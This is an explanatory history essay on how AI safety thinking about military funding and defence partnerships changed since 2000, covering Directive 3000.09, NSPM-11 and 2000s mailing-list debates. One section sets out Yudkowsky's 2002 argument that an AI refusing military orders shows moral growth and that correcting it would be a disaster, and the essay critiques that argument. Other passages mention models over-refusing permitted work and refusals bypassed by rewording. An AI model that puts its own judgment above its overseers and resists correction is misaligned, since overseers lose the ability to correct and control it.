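# How AI safety thinking about military funding and defence partnerships changed since 2000

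## What is in dispute: grants, contracts and military uses of AI

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Since 2000, people in the field have argued over whether to take research money from armed forces, whether to let them use AI systems, and on what terms. The argument started on mailing lists, among writers who had nothing that armed forces would want to buy. By 2026 it had reached the US federal courts, where the AI company Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025).

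The AI safety community has no formal membership. One of its oldest organisations is the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000 to build an AI that would be benevolent and stay that way. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. University groups, philanthropic funders and other nonprofits came later, as did safety teams inside the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models. People in the community disagree about many things, including military work. They overlap only partly with groups such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seek a ban on autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of human rights and the laws of war.

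### Defence money before 2000

Defence money funded the early growth of American academic AI. From the 1960s DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, paid for the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It also built the computer network from which the internet developed.

DARPA's most ambitious AI effort was the Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The planners drew the programme as a pyramid, with chips and new computer designs at the base; machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) in the middle; and military applications at the top. These applications were a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. In the preface to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the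 programme, Roland recalls that even its veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. A common complaint, which appears in Swarthmore College's undated course page *Military Funding*, is that DARPA paid for specific military applications before anyone had done the general research they depended on. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of the early 1980s, objected on moral grounds to handing military decisions to computers whose reliability nobody could establish.

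In 1988 DARPA proposed an eight-year, $390 million programme on neural networks, the technique behind today's models. DARPA had seven defence applications in mind, all sonar, radar or infrared sensor systems, and hoped to have a machine with the intelligence of a bee within five years. The Swarthmore College page leaves the ethics of taking such money to each researcher's conscience, which was roughly the position when the first AI safety organisations appeared.

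### Four kinds of involvement

People who argue about "working with the military" often mean different things. A defence grant, such as the neural network money of 1988, pays a researcher, usually at a university, to study something. The results may be years away from any weapon, especially in basic research (category 6.1 in the Pentagon's budget), which is fundamental science with no specified application. Such grants usually leave researchers free to publish, though some have refused them anyway. Other research contracts give the funder more control. When DARPA commissioned a book from the historian Roland, its agents insisted on an acceptable manuscript, but his university, Duke, maintained that he owed them only his best effort to understand the programme. A 1995 contract made publication subject to the buyer's approval. DARPA later withdrew its support, and Roland finished the book without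 it.

A defence ministry that buys a general AI model gets much the same product as a bank or hospital does. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the Pentagon in this way. Officials can use such a model to draft memos, write code or summarise intelligence, and the seller may not know which.

A seller can agree to some military uses of AI and refuse others, so each use is a separate decision. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons, which would select and engage targets with no human involvement. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the company also refused to drop a limit on mass surveillance from its contract.

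Building weapons means designing a system whose purpose is to apply force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Russia's V2U attack drone, which uses onboard AI to find its targets. The categories overlap, because a weapons maker may well build its product with a general model or with research funded by someone else's grant.

Grants, contracts and military uses of AI call for different arguments. A person may object to a grant because it steers research towards military problems, yet see no harm in a defence ministry's clerks using a chatbot. Another may think a targeting tool is defensible under the laws of war but refuse a grant that would speed up AI in general.

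### Usage policies, refusals and monitoring

A usage policy is the part of a customer's agreement with an AI company that lists what the customer may not do with the model. If the customer breaks it, the company can suspend the service, end the contract or go to court. A standard policy applies to everyone, but large buyers negotiate, and a defence ministry may obtain exceptions that the public never sees. The term "any lawful use", which the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept in 2026, replaces the company's list with the single requirement that the use be legal.

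AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. Unlike a usage policy, this training can stop a forbidden request when someone types it, and the model tends to refuse regardless of what the contract permits. Rewording a request sometimes gets past the refusal, and a model may also decline work that the customer is entitled to request. A company can train a version for government customers that refuses less.

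Technical monitoring means watching what customers do. Software scans requests and answers for signs of forbidden use, and staff look into whatever it flags. This depends on access to the traffic. If a ministry runs the model on a classified network, the company may see little or none of it.

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a model to rank forty buildings as targets for air strikes. The usage policy determines whether the officer's ministry has promised not to do this, the model's training determines whether it answers, and monitoring determines whether the company finds out. If the contract forbids the request but the model readily answers it on a network the company cannot see, the company is relying on the customer's good faith.

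The US government has moved to reduce the company's leverage. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts are to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and agency heads are to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum. A company that cannot switch off its model loses its quickest way to enforce its usage policy. These demands will probably become standard contract requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

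### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. States have no agreed definition for use in international talks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the US Department of Defense has its own. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

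A semi-autonomous weapon can track, identify and prioritise targets and steer itself to them, as long as an operator has chosen the individual target or the specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a drone with orders to destroy any tank of a given model that it finds in a valley is autonomous, even though a person chose the model, the valley and the time. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020) that the Pentagon leaves no life-or-death decision to a machine, because a human decides which target "or type of target" to attack. Under these definitions, however, a weapon is autonomous if its operator chooses only the type of target.

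The directive's central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Allies word the standard differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes "meaningful human control" from British doctrine and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's principles.

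The rule comes with more concrete duties. The armed services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for more input. Operators need controls they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Lawyers must check that the weapon is lawful. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

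The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, or to operator-supervised defences that shoot at incoming missiles and other equipment to protect bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review.

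The directive is more permissive than its reputation suggests. Lawfare points out that it prohibits no type of weapon. It also does not require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. War on the Rocks has tried to correct the belief that it does, but a Pentagon official repeated it in June 2026, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

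It is also narrow. It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapon systems, and a language model that reads intelligence and proposes targets may not count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

The directive's January 2023 text appears to be current. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. No revised version seems to be public, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior review as current practice. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum on AI had "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement. That memorandum did not replace the directive, which still contains the requirement.

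Opinions differ on how much revising the directive would matter. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian harm. Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress write a requirement for human judgment into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would do so for planning attacks, but it borrows the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without making it more precise.

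### Two worries

Throughout this period, people have worried that armed forces will do harm with AI that works as intended, by using it against the wrong target, too many targets or their own citizens. The 2026 war in Iran made this worry concrete. NOTUS reported that models such as Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility. The reported cause was outdated data, and that account does not establish that a model picked the school. The case does fit a narrower complaint, that people may be unable to check targets as fast as AI produces them. Critics made this complaint at a Washington hearing in September, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can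 authenticate, critics warn*.

Keeping a person in charge is only a partial remedy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same spot, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that could flag contradictions in the evidence might have helped. Although the judgment that failed that day was human, he still argues that in close ground combat a machine should inform the decision and never make it. He reasons that reading a stranger's intent on a street full of civilians takes judgment, and he does not believe more data or computing power will supply it.

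The other worry is that an advanced AI might pursue ends its operators did not intend, and that they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. This risk depends less on the military's intentions than on the conditions under which it builds AI. Secrecy keeps outside researchers from finding faults, and developers cut testing short when they fear a rival. Engineers also design military systems to survive an enemy's attempts to disable them, which may make the systems harder for their owners to disable.

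In 2020, Work said the Pentagon wanted narrow systems for specific battlefield tasks, which engineers could test, and was "not pursuing general AI systems" that would make independent decisions in combat. Claude and ChatGPT are general models. Using them to analyse intelligence is consistent with the wording of Work's assurance, because people still command the strikes, but it removes his reason for confidence, because nobody can test a general model on every task it might be given. Wood and Hamilton add that small changes in training data can change a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

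Fear of misuse and fear of losing control of AI can lead to opposite advice. A person who mainly fears misuse will look hardest at targeting and surveillance, and may welcome a defence grant for making AI more reliable, while a person who mainly fears loss of control may object less to a single targeting tool than to a large grant that hastens general AI. Even when the military and safety researchers both want AI to be controllable, they may disagree about who should control it. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, NSPM-11 calls for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable. Few safety researchers would object to that, but the control belongs to the chain of command. A general would see the ban on vendors disabling their systems as protection against a supplier changing its mind during a war. A safety researcher may see it as removing one of the few ways of shutting a system down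 that the military does not control.

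## The transhumanist mailing lists, 2000 to 2009

In the early 2000s, much of the discussion about the dangers of advanced AI took place on two email lists. The Extropian list belonged to a branch of transhumanism, a movement whose members hoped to use technology to live longer and become more intelligent. SL4 was a newer list on advanced AI and the far future. Many subscribers to both expected a singularity, a time when machines would overtake human intelligence and keep improving themselves. Hardly any had worked for the armed forces, so they began by guessing what the military was doing.

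### Alarm and disbelief in 2000

On the Extropian list in September 2000, Samantha Atkins (2000) argued in *Why would AI want to be friendly?* that the people who built AI owed the public protection from its effects. J. R. Molloy asked what the public had ever done for AI's builders, and said that AI projects did not need the public's money because the US military was already spending millions on AI.

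Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) replied in the same thread, "This could be a nightmare." Poley asked what it would mean if armed forces were in an AI race, and if a machine that could learn better than people was only a decade and some billions of dollars away. Such machines could work on military science 24 hours a day.

Atkins (2000), replying to Poley, thought this unlikely. She said computers would need a new kind of hardware to match the complexity of a brain, and the software was a separate problem. She put AI of that kind at least two decades off, but added that she should probably shorten her estimate, because the average guess for basic nanotechnology had fallen from more than 20 years to about 12 between March and September. Eugene Leitl (2000), who joined the thread the next morning, doubted that a personal computer could match more than a primitive insect.

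In October, Molloy returned to the subject and suggested that a secret US agency might already have AI close to human level. Molloy reasoned that whoever built such an AI first would keep it secret, because its most valuable use would be breeding a better one. A member who wrote as Spudboy100 (2000) doubted that the military had the best people. Molloy (2000) replied that DARPA was funding the Golem Project, a robotics project at Brandeis University, and called this the visible part of an iceberg. Molloy was right about the funding, which was in line with what DARPA had done since the 1960s, but was guessing that there was more work hidden from the public.

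List members also disagreed about what AI would do in a war. Leitl (2000), in *Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, expected people to leave the control loop of advanced weapons because they react too slowly. On SL4 in March 2001, Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, imagined a machine gun that would time each shot to hit enemies and miss friends. James Rogers (2001), in *Military applications of SI*, answered that soldiers often cannot tell friend from enemy at arm's length. He asked how the gun would handle an enemy in the wrong uniform, or one in civilian clothes who hid his weapon before the gun detected it. He also thought more computing power would change little, since the most advanced American targeting systems then in testing ran on old, slow chips and the limits were mechanical. He expected machines to advise and aim, but wrote that "Humans will still pull the trigger."

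Leitl and Rogers made forecasts, but neither said what an AI researcher should do if the Pentagon offered money. That question came up in 2002, after a man who worked on Pentagon projects joined SL4.

### Stephen Reed and Cycorp

Stephen Reed worked at Cycorp, an Austin, Texas, company building Cyc, a store of common-sense facts and rules in a logical language. When Reed (2002) introduced the company to SL4 in May 2002, Cyc had more than 100,000 terms and a million facts. DARPA was paying for tools to make it easier to add knowledge to Cyc. In another DARPA project, Cycorp supplied the vocabulary for software that searched text for relationships relevant to counter-terrorism. The company's first product, which looked for ways an adversary could break into a computer network, was in use at what Reed called a strategic military facility.

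Reed helped manage the work this money funded. Cycorp's report to its sponsor lists him as a former manager of the knowledge-entry project, and according to a later conference biography, *Artificial Intelligence Entrepreneur*, he managed several DARPA projects in seven years at the company.

He also told SL4 how Cyc might become a seed AI, meaning an AI that improves its own design. Cycorp would extend Cyc's vocabulary until Cyc could describe its own behaviour, let the knowledge base govern that behaviour, and build up from there. Reed placed this "some time in the future", but it meant that a company with defence contracts hoped to build the kind of AI that the Singularity Institute considered the most important and most dangerous invention in history.

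*Development models* (Reed, 2005) described how Cycorp, with about 50 staff, supported itself through such work. Sponsors' needs determined the daily tasks, and managers tried hard to choose and shape those tasks so that they also advanced Cycorp's own AI goal. Reed credited the company's success with proposals to the satisfaction of earlier sponsors. Nothing in his account suggests that he saw a moral problem with this.

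### "Military Friendly AI"

In *Military Friendly AI*, dated 27 June 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, considered Reed's view of military work. He used "Friendly AI" to mean the kind of benevolent AI that the institute wanted to build. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he would have liked to call military development of such an AI too dangerous to consider, but his theory did not support that conclusion, and "as best as I can tell, Stephen Reed is right."

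As Yudkowsky restated it, Reed's position was that if people of conscience can join an army, obey orders and write weapons software, then a Friendly AI can do the same while it is young, whether by advising a battlefield commander or by controlling a weapon directly.

Yudkowsky granted that killing for what seem good reasons tends to corrupt people, but he saw no mechanism by which it would corrupt an AI. He thought the risk depended on the researcher's honesty with the AI. If the researcher sincerely believed the war was right, the AI could fight without "moral damage", even if the researcher was mistaken. In his view, an AI that had fought in an unjust war should say "Oops" when it grew up and get over it.

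Yudkowsky then considered a case that he himself found strange, in which the researcher tells the AI that the war is unjust but that it must fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because it will one day save more lives than it has taken. He thought that no human could go along with this and come out unharmed, but that an AI was alien enough to do so. He allowed that the researcher might suffer a moral breakdown, or that nobody should trust a person who attempted this, but he could not turn these objections to the researcher into a rule that AI must stay out of combat.

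Yudkowsky worried that the military would not let an AI develop morally. He gave the example of the Singularity Institute selling small AIs that targeted advertisements. If one refused to target cigarette ads, the institute would refund the customer and hold "an enormous celebration", because the AI had noticed a moral error that its makers had missed. He expected a military project to react differently to an AI that refused to fight in a certain war. Its staff would probably start by trying to argue the AI out of its objection, and their rationalisations could cripple the parts of it meant to repair mistakes. If the AI still refused, they might alter it directly to make it comply, which would "definitely break Friendliness development".

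This rested on a distinction between building a mind and building a tool. An army can copy a rifle, and both sides in a war can use it. Yudkowsky strongly suspected that if two copies of a Friendly AI fought on opposite sides and could talk to each other, at least one would stop fighting. He drew on the economist Robin Hanson's work on why fully rational agents cannot agree to disagree. In his view, a Friendly AI could not be a weapon in the ordinary sense, though it could become a soldier of conscience who would die before fighting for the wrong side.

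This gave Yudkowsky a practical test for funding. He wondered whether a DARPA grant would ever specify such a thing, and whether anyone could explain it to a general. He was outside the military and did not know, but if someone who knew the military said no, he would take that as a strong reason not to build a seed AI with money meant for a weapons system.

He thought the same thing could happen in a company as well as in the armed forces, or wherever developers answered to an authority that cared more about something else than about the singularity. The main danger, he said, was that commanders "might want a docile tool" and would therefore stunt the AI's moral development. He also said, "I don't intend to develop military AI myself," but gave no reason. The decision did not follow from his theory, since he had just said the theory could not rule out such work.

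If Reed or anyone else on SL4 answered the post, the answer is hard to find.

### How would an AI learn its values?

The argument depends on a theory of moral learning that Yudkowsky had developed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his account of how to design a benevolent AI. He had defended part of it on the Extropian list eighteen days before the military post, in *Fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He wrote that an AI should examine its programmers' opinions, work out the process that produced them, and absorb that process rather than copy the opinions. The process includes people's ability to see that they have been wrong. On that theory, an order to bomb a bridge is another opinion of fallible people, and the AI can later reject it by the standards it has learned from them.

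Nobody had built an AI that learned in this way. Engineers train today's large models on huge numbers of examples, then reward them for answers the trainers prefer. Such a model may not separate what it did from what it thinks is right. If its trainers reward it for destroying targets, it may come to value destroying targets and never recognise this as a mistake. Yudkowsky's confidence that combat does no lasting harm therefore does not apply to such a model, but his worry about trainers who punish it for refusing does.

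Yudkowsky's honesty condition is also weaker than it looks. It forbids a researcher from telling the AI anything the researcher does not believe, but people who rationalise a war usually believe their own rationalisations, so a sincere officer with a bad argument would satisfy it. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might detect signs of rationalisation in what its programmers typed or said, but he admitted that this was unlikely to happen early on, which is when he would have allowed the AI to fight. His unjust-war case has the same problem. The researcher in it asks the AI not to second-guess the researcher's ethics because the AI is still too young, and a commander who wanted a docile tool could repeat that request every year.

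The post covers harm to the AI and to its development. It barely covers the people the AI would kill, and leaves concern for them to the researcher's conscience. A reader who cares mainly about civilians in a war zone could accept every step of the argument and still think the conclusion irrelevant.

In his 2002 post, Yudkowsky treated it as a disaster if engineers corrected an AI that had refused an order, because he assumed that the refusal would be a sign of moral growth. This may surprise readers who know the later field, since much of AI safety is now about keeping the ability to correct an AI or shut it down. If the refusal came from a fault, the same engineers would be doing their job. The post offers no way to tell moral growth from a malfunction, and an army would need one before it could let a weapon refuse orders.

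Within a year, Yudkowsky was more cautious about young AIs. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an exchange from May 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that a young Friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all". If it had to act, it should do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because he would trust a programmer over an infant AI. This does not strictly contradict his earlier post, which discussed whether combat would spoil the AI rather than whether sending it would be wise, but fighting in a war would be an extreme form of the meddling he now opposed.

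### Why the lists resisted regulation

In May 2003 Yudkowsky was answering Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison who wanted governments to regulate AI. The transhumanist lists were an unpromising place to argue for that. In an Extropian thread on coercing the builders of AI, Yudkowsky (2000) had written that any such system "only makes the situation worse", and added, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope". Leitl was an exception. In a message quoted by Molloy (2000) in *Financial singularity*, he proposed temporary, enforceable limits on AI at or above human level, with tamper-proof packaging and possibly a shell of thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel.

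The resistance came partly from dislike of government and partly from the expectation that armed forces would keep developing AI after everyone else had stopped. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told Leitl that attempts to slow AI down would slow universities and nonprofits before companies, companies before armed forces, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Four days later Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) made the same point in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*. He expected a desktop computer to match the hardware of a human brain by 2020. To control AI after that, governments would have to watch every computer and programmer in the world, which would require either political union with China and Russia or nuclear war against them. Without such a union, competition would ensure that "well-funded military labs will build their superhuman warriors" before any terrorist could build a dangerous AI. Smigrodzki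 regretted this, telling Leitl, "I wish you were right."

Both men used the military as a reason not to restrain civilian research, but neither concluded that one might start by restraining the military.

### Hibbard's treaty

In 2003 Bill Hibbard responded to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which began with the question of who would own the most powerful machines. He expected them to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on researchers' desktops. He argued that the owners would choose the values, so a corporation's AI would pursue profit and a government's would pursue political and military power. Researchers' good intentions would not help much, because a government could seize their work and forbid them to publish it, as he said had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. He thought only a strong public movement could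 force governments and companies to build AI that served everyone.

Yudkowsky replied, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it fair ones, and that anyone who wanted an AI for something as "small and mean" as military power would lack the understanding to build it safely. He saw such people as a threat because they might destroy the world by accident, not because they might conquer it. He did not worry about programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, even if they had large social effects and powerful owners, and said he might write them off as "ordinary politics".

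Nearly every military use of AI since then falls into the category Yudkowsky set aside. A targeting system that picks the wrong building can kill many people without improving itself. His lack of interest in such systems was consistent with his expectation of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from the first capable AI to one far beyond human control. People who expected that had little reason to spend time on weapons policy. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also took part, thought the main disagreement was over how suddenly AI would arrive. He thought regulation and careful review might matter if it came gradually, but much less if it came all at once. He guessed that the pace would be somewhere in between.

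Hibbard was one of those who expected a gradual transition, with years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity. He thought this would give people time to become frightened and politicians time to act. He also rejected the idea that only incompetent people would build AI for power. In his answer to Yudkowsky, Hibbard (2003) wrote that "AIs with values for military victory may end up killing lots of people." He thought those who taught young AIs should go through the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

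Late that month, Hibbard (2003) responded to list members' objections in a long post. Some had claimed that rules would only hold back law-abiding projects. He answered that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on a far larger budget than any private group. He found it harder to answer the objection that other countries might not regulate, which he called a disturbing problem. He hoped that dictatorships would continue to disappear and that democracies would get better at working together. Two decades later, that hope looks optimistic, and his opponents' worry about foreign rivals looks more justified.

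Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation in enough detail that a government could enforce it. He said no one who had proposed regulating AI had ever managed this. Three days later, Hibbard (2003) responded with a draft regulation. It required any learning machine capable of at least N mathematical operations per second to start with human happiness as its only goal. Software trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language would measure it. Hibbard guessed that N should be 10<sup>15</sup>, about 25 times the computing power of the largest facility he mentioned. Harmless programs above the limit could be exempted on application.

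To enforce this, he proposed a strict scheme and a looser one. Under the strict scheme, only a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could build learning machines above the threshold. Chips would stop working if someone joined too many together without an inspection certificate, and the police would recruit informers among AI designers. The looser scheme would also license private projects, with inspectors inside their design teams.

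Under the proposal, countries would sign treaties prohibiting military use of learning machines above the threshold, like the treaties on certain types of weapons. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate inspections.

This was an early proposal to limit military AI by computing power, and some of its details are now outdated. A single AI chip now performs about 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so the limit would cover ordinary servers. Hibbard anticipated a similar problem, as one of his "wild cards" was human-level AI on a machine ten thousand times weaker than the threshold. A limit on "use" would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can count chips, but the same chips can plan a hospital's rota or an air campaign. Hibbard's strict scheme would also have given a government a monopoly on powerful AI, although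 he had warned that governments would want it for military power. He relied on voters to prevent that. He admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine his ideas.

Even so, the treaty addresses one of the strongest arguments against him. Yudkowsky had said that armed forces would be the last to adopt restraint. A treaty on military use would apply to them directly, and if it worked at all, it would reduce the fear of rivals that made restraint elsewhere look foolish. It is unclear whether it could have worked, and nobody on the lists seems to have responded to the military clause in particular.

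Hibbard became convinced that the institute's supporters had contempt for democracy, and compared them with Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. This was unfair to Yudkowsky, whose stated reasons were mostly about whether officials could recognise a safe AI design. Yudkowsky said he could not yet write guidelines for this himself.

### Goertzel asks DARPA for money

Goertzel ran a small company, Novamente, that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and reason across many subjects as people do. In 2005 DARPA announced a programme on "biologically-inspired cognitive architectures" to develop computer models of human thought based on psychology and brain science. Its ultimate goal was to simulate human behaviour and approach human performance in a wide range of situations. This was close to Novamente's own goal, and Goertzel applied.

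DARPA rejected Goertzel's bid for funding, and the rejection "came with zero explanation", he wrote in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program* (2005) on SL4. At about the same time he lost a bid to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, even though its reviewers had given him nearly the top mark in every category. He concluded that political connections mattered as much as science. He had won government grants and contracts before, but only for narrow work such as language processing and bioinformatics. Money for general AI was so scarce that every announcement drew many applicants, and tired reviewers could not judge a design from a short proposal.

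He planned to keep applying and to improve his connections. He complained that writing proposals took time away from building AGI, which was moving at an "unpleasantly slow" pace for lack of funds. The list had been founded out of concern about unsafe AI, but his message did not discuss whether a military agency was the right sponsor for a general AI, or what DARPA might do with one. He also did not mention Yudkowsky's test from three years earlier, which was whether the funder would accept an AI that might refuse its orders.

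A shortage of funding is probably part of the explanation. A researcher with several willing funders can consider what each one wants, but Goertzel, a member of the list, had none for the work he cared about. In 2005 DARPA was unwilling to fund him even to build AI, though it later paid for research on making AI safe.

### Goertzel speaks to the officers

Four years later, Goertzel was giving ethical advice to the people who had turned him down, or to their colleagues. In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) wrote that about half his audience were officers in uniform. As a child he had gone with his parents on marches against the Vietnam War. He wrote that he still generally opposed war, but that his main political aim was now a smooth path to a good singularity, and he had to consider military force potentially positive if it could help with that.

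An earlier speaker had argued that it is sometimes acceptable to build robots that decide whether to kill. Goertzel did not particularly disagree. He reasoned that if people may kill in extreme circumstances, they may also build robots to do it in those circumstances. His argument is close to the comparison with soldiers that Yudkowsky had taken from Reed.

Another speaker wanted an international ban on lethal decisions by AI, similar to the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, partly to prevent an arms race. Goertzel told the officers that nobody could enforce it. He said missiles and tanks would run on automatic systems, and the line between lethal and other decisions would be unclear. A ban would achieve very little if it stopped a robot from deciding to kill but let it decide to enter a place where killing was the only rational choice. Even if the line were clear, enemies would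 not let each other inspect their robots' hardware and software to confirm that a human was making the decisions. He thought nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were easier to check.

Goertzel's point about the line is a good one, as the Pentagon's later attempt to separate autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons shows. His point about checking is less decisive. Neither the treaty banning biological weapons nor the one banning blinding lasers has an inspection system. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale, which supports Goertzel, but countries have mostly kept to the laser ban. A ban that nobody can verify may still influence what armies buy and what engineers are willing to build, which is roughly what the campaigners who took up the idea in the following decade hoped.

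Some of the officers feared that if the US held back, others would pull ahead. They were interested in Goertzel's report that Chinese AI researchers were enthusiastic, creative and well funded. They worried that China might pass advanced AI to others who were hostile. Goertzel sensed little fear of war with China itself, given how closely the two economies were tied.

Over lunch a fighter pilot told Goertzel that pilots must memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight, and that the rules change often with politics. Since nobody can recall them all in the air, pilots rely on intuition, and the pilot concluded that AI could not make the right judgments. Goertzel had seen something similar in a simulation he built for a military agency, where simulated soldiers who followed doctrine exactly did not behave like real ones. But he thought AI could make the right judgments, because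 a machine could remember every rule and might one day also have the judgment that people get from experience. He told the officers that machines, if built correctly, would eventually be more ethical than humans, but he offered no evidence that anyone knew how to build them that way.

Goertzel came away impressed that the military had invited such varied opinions, including those of "out-there transhumanists like me". He was still uneasy about the weapons: "I don't have a great gut feeling about superintelligent battlebots." He and his colleagues were working on a peaceful and benevolent AGI, which he hoped to create before smart battlebots became widespread. Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about a good deal, but both planned to respond to military AI by finishing their own AI first.

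### Who was speaking for whom

About a dozen people wrote or prompted the messages described here, and most were giving opinions on something they had no power over. Only Reed and Goertzel described their own work for government sponsors. Yudkowsky was speaking for himself when he refused to build military AI. A year later he told Hibbard that he was "not for sale at any price", and that such choices were his own and all that he controlled. Neither statement was a Singularity Institute policy on defence grants.

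The majority view on regulation is clearer, though the main evidence for it comes from Hibbard, who was losing the argument at the time. He believed that most members of SL4 wanted AI left unregulated. Leitl's proposals show that the lists were not unanimous. Nor did everyone who worried about AI share the Extropians' politics. In *Superlative Summary* (2007), a discussion on a blog critical of transhumanism, a commenter called "Utilitarian" took AI seriously but said they were neither a libertarian nor an extropian. Another participant replied that the ideas of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed laissez-faire capitalism, still ran through the whole discussion of AI to an embarrassing degree.

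## Defence grants for AI and alignment research, 2004 to 2026

Researchers on defence grants usually publish their results, which anyone can read, including a rival army. Critics of such grants therefore talk less about what a particular product will do and more about how the money affects researchers and their field, while defenders ask who else would fund the work.

Goertzel raised neither point when he applied to DARPA in 2005. University researchers in AI and robotics had been arguing about both for years, mostly without considering superintelligence. Their arguments came up again in 2026, when a DARPA-funded project began recruiting researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

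### Kuipers's refusal

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist then at the University of Texas at Austin, explained his position in the essay "Why don't I take military funding?" (2004). When he finished his doctorate in the late 1970s, he wanted to keep studying cognitive maps, the mental layouts people use to find their way around. The only agency interested in funding this "wanted to build smart cruise missiles", he recalled in The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War* (about 2003). He switched to AI in medicine.

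Kuipers, a pacifist, acknowledged that military agencies fund some valuable research. He still refused their money because he saw refusal as a testimony, and "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful", as he told the student newspaper Trinity News. A refusal without exceptions was clear without explanation, but if he had rejected missile guidance and taken a Navy grant for something harmless, onlookers would have needed to know his reasons to learn anything from his choice.

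Kuipers accepts that DARPA has paid for good projects, so listing them does not answer him. A more relevant objection is that a testimony has to reach somebody, and in 2003 few people were following his example. The physicist Steven Weinberg told The Village Voice that many scientists had refused military money during the Vietnam War but that he knew of nobody doing so at the time of the interview.

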